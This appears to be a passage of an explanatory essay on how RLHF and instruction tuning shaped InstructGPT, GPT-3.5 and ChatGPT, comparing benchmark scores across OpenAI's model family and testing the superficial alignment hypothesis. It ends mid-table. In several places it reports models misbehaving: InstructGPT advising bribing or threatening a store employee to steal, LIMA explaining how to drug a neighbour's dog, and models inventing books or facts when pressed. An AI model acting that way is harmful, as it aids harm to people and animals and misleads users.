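InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when asked to be respectful, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Both results fit a model that had become better at following instructions of any kind. Human raters found the same pattern when the models were asked to be respectful and when they were given no instruction. They judged the SFT model the least toxic but liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

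The bias tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one about a mechanic finishing "his" repair and one about a mechanic finishing "her" repair. A model without bias should assign both the same probability. On the team's two benchmarks, InstructGPT's probabilities were no closer to equal than GPT-3's. They became less equal when it was asked to be respectful, though this may only mean that it had become more certain of its choices in general.

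Labelers had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, and InstructGPT complied with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without being caught, GPT-3 listed similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of advice that included bribing or threatening an employee. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they follow harmful instructions.

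### The alignment tax

Fine-tuning a model to do what people want can make it worse at other tasks, a cost known as the alignment tax. OpenAI worried about it because developers may prefer a less cooperative model if it is more capable. The team added the pretraining mix (text from GPT-3's original training data) to PPO to reduce this cost. SQuAD has questions about a paragraph, and DROP has questions that require counting or comparing numbers in one. The scores are for the 175-billion-parameter models:

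| Test | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
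| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With worked examples, the mix eliminated the loss on SQuAD and recovered about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the final model beat GPT-3. Results were weaker without examples, especially on DROP, where the mix recovered only about a seventh of the loss. Most of that loss was already present in the SFT model, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause.

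Some of this tax may come from format. SQuAD and DROP score an answer by how closely its words match a reference. If the reference is "25 to 44", a full sentence containing those words loses points for the extra ones. Worked examples show the model how short the answer should be, which would explain why DROP scores recovered so much better with them. The drop in translation is harder to explain this way, because the expected answer is already a full sentence.

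### Weaknesses of the test

Customers had written most of the test prompts as plain instructions for InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which already contained the examples and careful openings it needed. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. InstructGPT is therefore unlikely to have won only because of how the prompts were written.

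The check with held-out labelers is less reassuring because OpenAI hired them through the same two companies as the others, and they too were contractors judging mostly English text. Their agreement with the original labelers suggests that InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but it is weak evidence of what people with different backgrounds would prefer. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzed Chatbot Arena votes on 23 models and found pairs of models whose order reversed depending on the language of the prompt.

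Labelers, rather than the customers who had asked for help, rated the answers. They had to guess the purpose of a request from its text, and they didn't go on to use the answer as a customer might. They marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear.

OpenAI also picked its final models partly by their human ratings. This can make the winner look better than it is, because the best-rated of several similar models is often just the luckiest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that predicts winning about 64% of votes on the Arena's scale. The effect on InstructGPT was probably much smaller, because the team compared only two learning rates for its largest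 model, with and without the pretraining mix.

### Preference and correctness

Raters can prefer an output that is wrong. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there were many theories and attributed some to experts. GPT-3's reply, about tasting the essence of enlightenment, was no more accurate, but InstructGPT's looks much more like an answer.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied about 136,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2025, including 2,143 on math problems with a definite answer. They had two AI models check the answers and kept only the cases where the two agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas and calculations that needed precision, such as taxes and discounts.

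That is well above chance, so the votes carry information about correctness. But voters chose a winner 56% of the time when both math answers were right, and 79% of the time when the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there". Jung and colleagues suspect that the style of explanation decided many of the math votes, while the choices between replies to greetings look arbitrary.

Errors may be even harder to notice outside math, because a voter can't check them by redoing a calculation. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is far too small to estimate rates. One user, an expert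 in Italian comics, questioned the model until it invented something, while another dismissed accurate statements about vaccines as propaganda.

Presentation also affects votes, and it is sometimes relevant to quality. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people comparing research answers preferred those that cited a wider range of sources. Citations that didn't match the reference list, a real fault that readers can check, lowered an answer's win rate by about 10%. The effects of length and formatting are harder to interpret. Chatbot Arena's ranking changes when researchers adjust for them, but *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out that the adjustment can't show whether a well-organized answer won because it looked better or because it was easier to use.

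People's standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million blind votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that rated both answers bad averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner. InstructGPT's win rates also come from choosing between answers, so they should be more stable over time than its scores from 1 to 7.

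## Separating the effect of rankings from other changes in GPT-3.5

OpenAI compared InstructGPT with the GPT-3 model it was fine-tuned from, so the differences between them came from fine-tuning. ChatGPT also had a newer base model, so some of its advantage over GPT-3 may not have come from human feedback. OpenAI has not released a version of ChatGPT trained without rankings, but it did sell access to several related models. Researchers could run the same tests on all of them and use the results as a rough natural experiment.

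### The family tree

| Model | Released | Starting model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | June 2020 | None | Next-token prediction |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | Not disclosed | Next-token prediction on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | PPO |
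| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo in the API) | November 2022; API version March 2023 | An unnamed GPT-3.5 model | Demonstrations, then PPO |

Most of these details come from OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", a web page from late 2022 that now survives only in an archive. Ye, Chen and colleagues used it to draw the family tree in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). The index was also the first place OpenAI publicly used the name GPT-3.5. Until then, customers could not have known that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had different base models.

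Parts of the tree are uncertain. Ye and colleagues connect GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with a dashed arrow because OpenAI did not say how their training differed. They describe text-davinci-003 as an improved text-davinci-002, which could mean that PPO started from that model's parameters or from a fresh copy of the base model. They also place gpt-3.5-turbo after text-davinci-003, but in its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI mentioned only a model in the GPT-3.5 series. They suspect gpt-3.5-turbo was the smaller model because it cost a tenth as much to use.

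### A model mistaken for RLHF

According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME (fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated outputs), without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It used PPO only for text-davinci-003. But for most of 2022, many people outside OpenAI believed text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT made this belief easy to form. It described RLHF as the core technique and said that the InstructGPT models were now the default on OpenAI's API. A footnote added that the API versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which a forthcoming publication would describe.

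One of the people misled had written a widely read essay that named RLHF in its title as the cause of text-davinci-002's oddly uniform outputs. In November 2022, the writer published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The writer had discussed the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

The correction matters because people had been using text-davinci-002 as evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a language model. But FeedME may not be entirely separate from RLHF. According to a reader's comment on the correction, Jan Leike said the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Leike did not say whether any of those models had been trained with PPO, but if some had, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate the results of RLHF without going through it.

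The argument started again in February 2025 with a forum post titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, which called the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying". One commenter disagreed that OpenAI had explicitly lied, but conceded that anyone not reading the documentation very carefully would have taken text-davinci-002 for InstructGPT, and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to clear this up, though individual researchers had clarified it. The original critic then asked for an example of someone who had read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the index, and said that OpenAI had been extremely misleading for at least ten months.

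It is hard to argue that OpenAI lied, since it disclosed in the footnote that the methods differed. But it did not say that the difference was the absence of reinforcement learning, the technique the rest of the announcement was about.

### How much came with the new base model

In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the whole family under the same conditions. Most of their prompts included one worked example, and they graded what the model wrote. The last row is the unweighted average of their ten tests of knowledge and common sense, seven of which are listed here. The ChatGPT column is for the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

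| Test | davinci | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.5 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 17.8 | 23.5 | 29.2 | 28.2 | 38.1 | 39.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.3 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| ARC, harder set (science) | 35.9 | 53.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
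| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 53.6 | 51.1 | 84.9 | 66.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 22.8 | 34.6 | 56.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 78.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 48.0 | 54.6 | 67.6 | 65.5 | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Average of ten tests | 39.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 67.5 |

The largest jump by far is from davinci to code-davinci-002, both base models. The average score rose by 27 points and the MMLU score doubled, without any human rankings or ratings. OpenAI's later changes to the GPT-3.5 models, up to and including ChatGPT, moved the average by only a few points in either direction.

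Four of the models form a neat two-by-two comparison, because OpenAI applied FeedME to both base models:

| Base model | Average without fine-tuning | Average after FeedME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.6 | 62.1 |

The newer base model scored 27 points higher than the older one without fine-tuning and 14 points higher with it. FeedME raised the older model's score by 9 points but lowered the newer model's by between 3 and 4, with declines on eight of the ten tests.

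This is probably because FeedME taught a skill that the newer base model already had, which is writing answers in a form that the grading program recognizes. A model loses the point if it can identify the right answer but doesn't write it in that form. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scores below the 25% it would get by guessing among the four endings, but it gets about 78% when researchers instead compare the probabilities it assigns to the endings. GPT-3 often failed to pick up the format from one example. Fine-tuning helped with that, but the newer base model did better even without it. Some of its 27-point lead must therefore also come from format rather than knowledge.

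PPO, the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, raised the average by 2 points. Scores rose about 10 points on Natural Questions and fell about 10 on LAMBADA. The drop makes sense because LAMBADA tests next-word prediction, and each round of fine-tuning took GPT-3.5 further from that. The gain on Natural Questions is harder to explain, since labelers' rankings contain few answers to trivia questions. PPO presumably made the model better at giving answers it already had, unless OpenAI also changed the training data.

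These results undercut an influential early interpretation of text-davinci-002. In Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organizations with five worked examples per prompt. On the core tests, text-davinci-002 came first in accuracy, in robustness to changes such as typos, and in fairness across changes such as dialect. A 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic finished in the top three on all three measures, even though another model tested was more than ten times its size. These were the only two large models in the test that had been tuned to follow instructions, so the team suggested that instruction tuning has broad advantages.

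Liang's team also noted that very little was known about how OpenAI had built text-davinci-002. Now that we know how the models are related, the obvious alternative explanation for its win is its base model, which outscored it on most of Zheng's tests. The Anthropic model is better evidence for instruction tuning because it did well despite its size, though its base model may also have contributed.

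### What worked examples reveal

Ye and colleagues tested six of the models on nine language-understanding tasks, using 21 datasets. They ran each test with zero, one and three worked examples, and tried three wordings of the prompt. This design helps to separate whether a model can do a task from whether it will do it when simply asked, which a single score mixes together.

Plain GPT-3 often wouldn't. The researchers had ended their prompts with the word "Answer", and when they removed it, davinci stopped giving usable answers on most of the datasets they checked. The GPT-3.5 models show a subtler version of the same problem. These are some of their scores, averaged over the three wordings:

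| Test | Worked examples | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | None | 37.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| QQP | Three | 79.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | None | 48.4 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | Three | 75.0 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) | None | 83.6 | 78.6 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
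| SQuAD | Three | 86.6 | 82.7 | 89.6 | 80.7 |
| ACE 2005 (finding names in text) | None | 25.1 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 32.7 |
| ACE 2005 | Three | 67.5 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 48.5 |

QQP, a yes-or-no task, is the clearest case. Without examples, the base model scored 38%. FeedME added 25 points and PPO another 18. With three examples in the prompt, the base model reached 79%, and all four models scored within 4 points of one another. On MNLI, text-davinci-003 led the base model by 16 points without examples and trailed it by 3 with them. A user could therefore have got most of the gains from human feedback on these two tests by including three examples in the prompt. Those gains are still large for people who have never heard of few-shot prompting.

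SQuAD scores seem to show the opposite, falling at every step from the base model to gpt-3.5-turbo. Much of the fall comes from the same penalty for extra words that may have lowered InstructGPT's scores, because gpt-3.5-turbo tends to reply in full sentences, as Ye and colleagues explain. With three examples, its rate of exact matches rose from 28% to 64%, while text-davinci-003 recovered completely and got the best score of the four models.

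Stanford's later benchmark, *HELM Lite*, ran into the same difficulty. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) warn that chat models lose points for correct answers in the wrong format because they are "too chatty". For some models, they added a line to the prompt saying that it was critical to follow the format of the examples. They still think the penalty is fair when a program has to read the output, but a person reading the same reply would hardly care.

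Format doesn't explain every loss. On ACE 2005, adding three examples to the prompt raised the base model's score by 42 points but barely changed text-davinci-002's, which suggests that fine-tuning may have made it worse at learning from a prompt. Ye and colleagues suggest this explanation for some of their results on film reviews. But the evidence is inconsistent, because on CoNLL 2003, another dataset for finding names, the base model with three examples did worse than the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. The researchers also tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset because OpenAI limited access to it. For a score near 80%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small gaps between code-davinci-002 and the other models could be due to chance.

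Ye and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes responses more human-like "rather than directly improving" performance. They report that text-davinci-003 matched text-davinci-002 on most tasks and did worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two texts mean the same. That is roughly right for prompts with examples, but it understates the performance of text-davinci-003, the PPO-trained model, on prompts without them. On QQP, a test of whether two texts mean the same, text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-002 in every setting, by 18 points when the prompt had no examples. On MRPC, a smaller dataset for the same task, it was slightly behind.

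### FeedME against PPO

Benchmarks like these leave out most of what people ask a chatbot to write. In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale AI compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on a few tasks that are more typical. The company had supplied human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in showing improvement, but some of its results were unfavorable.

One task was to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples, the older model labeled 91.6% correctly and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about as good as the older model's with examples. QQP showed the same pattern.

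The difference in writing was easier to see. Asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 wrote lines that mostly didn't rhyme, while text-davinci-003 wrote rhyming couplets. Summaries of Wikipedia introductions by text-davinci-003 were also about 65% longer, and when Scale AI asked for a single sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale AI thought the extra information was usually helpful but called the summaries wordy.

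The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* includes an example in which the longer answer is clearly better. A user asked which backend frameworks could run a web application and what their pros and cons are. Text-davinci-002 named three frameworks and added that each has its own pros and cons. Text-davinci-003 gave the pros and cons of each of three options. Both models evidently had knowledge of the subject, but only text-davinci-003 answered the full question.

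When OpenAI released the new model, Leike similarly said that it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, according to The Decoder.

One participant in a forum discussion, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gave RLHF far more credit. They attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it, arguing that it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. A reply called the qualitative difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 "modest". The first participant was wrong about the models, because a new base model also came between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and it accounts for most of the gain on Zheng's tests.

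### Did training on code make the difference?

OpenAI has not explained why code-davinci-002 was so much better than GPT-3. The company offered it as a programming model, as its name suggests, and training on billions of lines of public source code may have helped.

Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) took up this idea less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, in an essay that tried to trace each of the new models' abilities to its source. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) summarize them as arguing that training on code was at least partly responsible for the improvement from the 001 models to the 002 models. Fu, Peng and Khot emphasized complex reasoning, keeping track of connections across a long text, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps before answering.

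Training on code could plausibly have improved GPT-3.5. Code is highly structured, and a program often uses a variable hundreds of lines after defining it, so a model that keeps track of earlier code can better predict the next token. But the evidence came from comparing finished models. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained for longer, or on more or better text, and any of these could have produced the same improvement.

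In a controlled test, Petty and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on mixtures of web text and code from GitHub, with five training runs for each mixture. In one set of runs, they held the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code until it made up half of the data. The first set compares code with the same amount of text, and the second measures the effect of adding code without removing any text.

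Training on more code made the models better at arithmetic and at tasks with a formal output, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation. It could also make them worse at tasks that depend on grammar and word forms, or on knowledge of the world. Overall, it made scores vary more across tasks and raised them on the tasks the models did best.

Earlier experiments were more favorable to training on code but less well controlled. Petty and colleagues describe one in which a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better at logical, legal and scientific reasoning than a text-only model of the same size. But the model trained on code also saw more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion, which could explain the result.

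The controlled test supports a narrow form of the hypothesis, that code helps with some kinds of structured reasoning. It can't settle the question for GPT-3.5, because its models had 374 million parameters and GPT-3 had nearly 470 times as many. Code is also a poor explanation for the rest of the improvement. Code-davinci-002 beat GPT-3 by 21 points on TriviaQA, but in Petty's experiment code, if anything, hurt factual knowledge. More or better text is a more likely cause of that gain.

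### Dividing the credit

The natural experiment has two flaws that make it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the rankings. First, OpenAI may have changed the data along with the method. It cautioned in its model index that models generally used the best datasets available at the time, so two models trained in the same way might have learned from different data. Text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002. If it was also trained on newer or better demonstrations, comparing the two overstates the effect of PPO.

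The second flaw, unlike the first, could make the comparison understate PPO's effect. Text-davinci-002 may already have had part of the benefit of RLHF, because labelers rated the samples used in FeedME and RLHF models may have written some of them. The comparison therefore measures what PPO added to a model already shaped by human ratings, rather than what it would add to one trained only on demonstrations. The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence of the latter, because OpenAI kept the base model fixed and labelers still clearly preferred the PPO model to the SFT model.

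Neither flaw casts much doubt on the role of the base model. Code-davinci-002 had no fine-tuning on human feedback, yet it already had nearly all of the knowledge and problem-solving ability that these tests found in ChatGPT. Human feedback, including demonstrations and ratings as well as rankings, made that ability available to someone who types a plain request. FeedME achieved a good part of this without reinforcement learning.

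PPO on rankings accounts for the remaining changes, which are a further gain in answering without examples, fuller answers, and better control of form, as in the rhyming poem. These improvements matter more in a chatbot than on a benchmark, but their size in ChatGPT itself is unknown. ChatGPT's average on Zheng's tests was 3 points higher than text-davinci-003's, but ChatGPT also had different training data and perhaps a smaller network. OpenAI never offered a version trained on the trainers' conversations but not on rankings.

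## What the fine-tuning drew out and what it added

If the base model already had most of ChatGPT's knowledge, human feedback may have done little more than bring it out. OpenAI made that argument about InstructGPT in January 2022, writing that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach through prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the training could teach the model only a limited amount because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training.

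### How far the compute argument goes

The compute figure is right. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training:

$$\frac{4.9 + 60}{3640} \approx 1.8\%$$

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days spent on reinforcement learning probably went to training that didn't use human feedback. During that stage, the model also trained on about two million passages of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. If each passage filled the model's 2,048-token window, they totaled 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of GPT-3's original 300 billion, and used about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. That leaves about 9 for learning from rewards. Adding about 5 for training on the demonstrations brings the total to about 14, or 0.4% of GPT-3's original compute.

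The rankings also contain very little information. There are 362,880 ways to order nine outputs, so one ranking of nine holds at most about 18 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). Even if labelers had ranked nine outputs for all 33,207 prompts, without ties, the rankings would fit in 80 kilobytes, which is too little to teach a model much history or chemistry.

But a small share of compute doesn't rule out new abilities, because a short training run can change a model a great deal. Reinforcement learning without the extra text left InstructGPT about 20 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD, the test of questions about a paragraph. If so little training can lower a score that much, it might also add abilities. A few hundred worked solutions could, in principle, teach a method that applies to thousands of problems. To find out whether that happened, researchers have to compare what the model could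 do before and after fine-tuning.

### A test for unlocking

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation, which makes behavior the model could already produce more likely, from creation, which expands the range of behavior it can reach. Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good enough demonstrations may teach a model things it would not have come up with, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behavior more likely.

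One way to test whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or added it is to give the base model better prompts and many attempts. If the base model produces the answer, fine-tuning only made that answer easier to get; if it never does, fine-tuning added something. GPT-3 answered the question about a list in a short program roughly half the time without any fine-tuning, so in that case fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had.

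The result depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An answer the model gives 1% of the time has a 63% chance of turning up within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. A one-in-a-million answer needs about three million attempts to reach 95%, more than any user will make. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, right answers turn up easily by chance. A model that guesses among four options has a 76% chance of picking the right one within five attempts.

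Strictly speaking, PPO can't create anything, because the reward only multiplies probabilities that the model already has. In practice, though, it matters how hard an answer was to reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures this difficulty as the length of the program needed to reach a given level of performance on a task. It compares versions of two small open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, from different stages of training. Reaching the same strong performance took much shorter programs with the fine-tuned versions than with the base models. On this scale, an ability that is almost impossible to reach differs only in degree from one that is missing.

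### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI ran the most direct comparison on GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model and to the same model after RLHF. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| AMC 12 (math competition) | 20.0 | 32.0 |
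| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the average hardly moved. OpenAI concluded that the training did not substantially alter the base model's capability. The exams with large score changes are short. The gain on the 25-question AMC 12 was three questions, and the gain in chemistry and the loss in microeconomics were each equivalent to eight questions out of 60. Swings of that size in both directions could be mostly chance, though real changes in particular subjects can't be ruled out.

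The test's format helped the base model. Each prompt began with several solved questions, each with a written explanation and the letter of the answer, which gave the base model a pattern to follow. The equal scores therefore show that RLHF added little for someone who writes prompts like that, but not how the base model would respond to a student who simply pastes in a question. OpenAI left out the exams' essays and other written answers, the kind of output a chatbot mostly produces, because its way of collecting them probably favored a model that follows instructions.

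TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular myths, gave a different result in the same report. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 but improved greatly after RLHF. The base model may well have already contained the correct answers. A familiar saying such as "You can't teach an old dog new tricks" is likely text, and human feedback can train a model to give the true answer instead. That would count as elicitation, but of a much more valuable kind than learning where to put the answer. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained questions from the benchmark.

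### One thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, fine-tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, and a small amount should be enough.

To test it, they took a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model, made by Meta, and fine-tuned it on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers. They chose 750 of these from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. They wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from a research dataset. They used no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial chatbots and models:

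| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with PPO) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples. In a separate experiment with a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers.

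None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and the model failed to follow the user's requests within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The model had probably already learned most of what it needed to hold a conversation, since 30 examples seem too few to teach it.

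The comparison with text-davinci-003 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two models had different base models, so LIMA may have won because LLaMA was better at these tasks. The study did not isolate the effect of RLHF by also training the same LLaMA model on rankings. The 65% also includes ties. Human preferences did influence LIMA through a kind of ranking, because its 400 answers from Stack Exchange were the ones readers had voted to the top for their questions, each with a score of at least 10.

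LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it tended to fail when the bad intention was only implied. When a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak response. Reinforcement learning may improve reliability more than it improves the typical answer, but average preference scores would hardly show this.

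### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how fine-tuning changes a model's answers token by token. They had a fine-tuned model write a response, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen.

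They did this for 1,000 prompts with Llama-2 7B and its chat version, which Meta had trained with demonstrations and RLHF. The base model also ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions, and in its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about a dog breed, it ranked the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length first. The tokens it ranked low mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", and were most common near the start of a response. Two other models, fine-tuned only on demonstrations, had a similarly small share of changed tokens.

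These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. At every position, the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote, so its own earlier choices never affect what comes next. If the two agreed independently at 77.7% of positions, the base model's first choices would match an entire 20-token answer only 0.6% of the time. The count also treats all tokens alike, so changing "can" to "cannot", which reverses the meaning of an answer, counts the same as adding a polite "Thank". And since the chat model was trained with both demonstrations and RLHF, these figures don't isolate the effect of the rankings.

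### A prompt in place of training

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behavior from base models without any training. They wrote a prompt of 1,011 tokens, with a description of a helpful and honest assistant followed by three example requests and answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and safety. These are the averages:

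| Base model | Request in a simple template | With the three-example prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The fine-tuned Llama-2 models were trained with RLHF, while the Mistral one was trained only on demonstrations. With the prompt, the two stronger base models scored slightly higher than their fine-tuned versions. Better prompting could therefore draw most of what these grades measure out of the base models without fine-tuning.

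But the wording of the examples mattered a lot. When the team used ordinary examples with short, plain answers, Llama-2 7B averaged only 3.18. For the successful prompt, they rewrote the answers to restate the question warmly, give a detailed list and finish with a friendly summary. They took this style from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they suspect that those models use so many lists because of what their reward models learned from human feedback. So the style may have come from RLHF, and others could then copy it with three examples, but before ChatGPT came out in 2022 they didn't have that model to copy.

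Even with the prompt, the open models remained weak at math and coding, and Lin and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for such tasks. But fine-tuning can also introduce errors. When asked whether Facebook's company had changed its name, the Mistral base model with the prompt correctly answered that it had, while the fine-tuned version said it had not.

### Gains that grow with the data

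Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis looks true largely because its supporters tested chat. They chose tasks with answers that a grader could check, and fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

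The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 10, each tenfold increase in data would multiply the score by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26. Accuracy can't grow like this forever, since it can't exceed 100%, but it was still growing at several thousand examples on tasks such as grade-school math.

They also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples directly with 1,000 examples of a particular task, using Llama-3 8B for both. GPT-4o then picked the better answer, following the instructions from the LIMA study:

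| Test | Fine-tuning data | Correct | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
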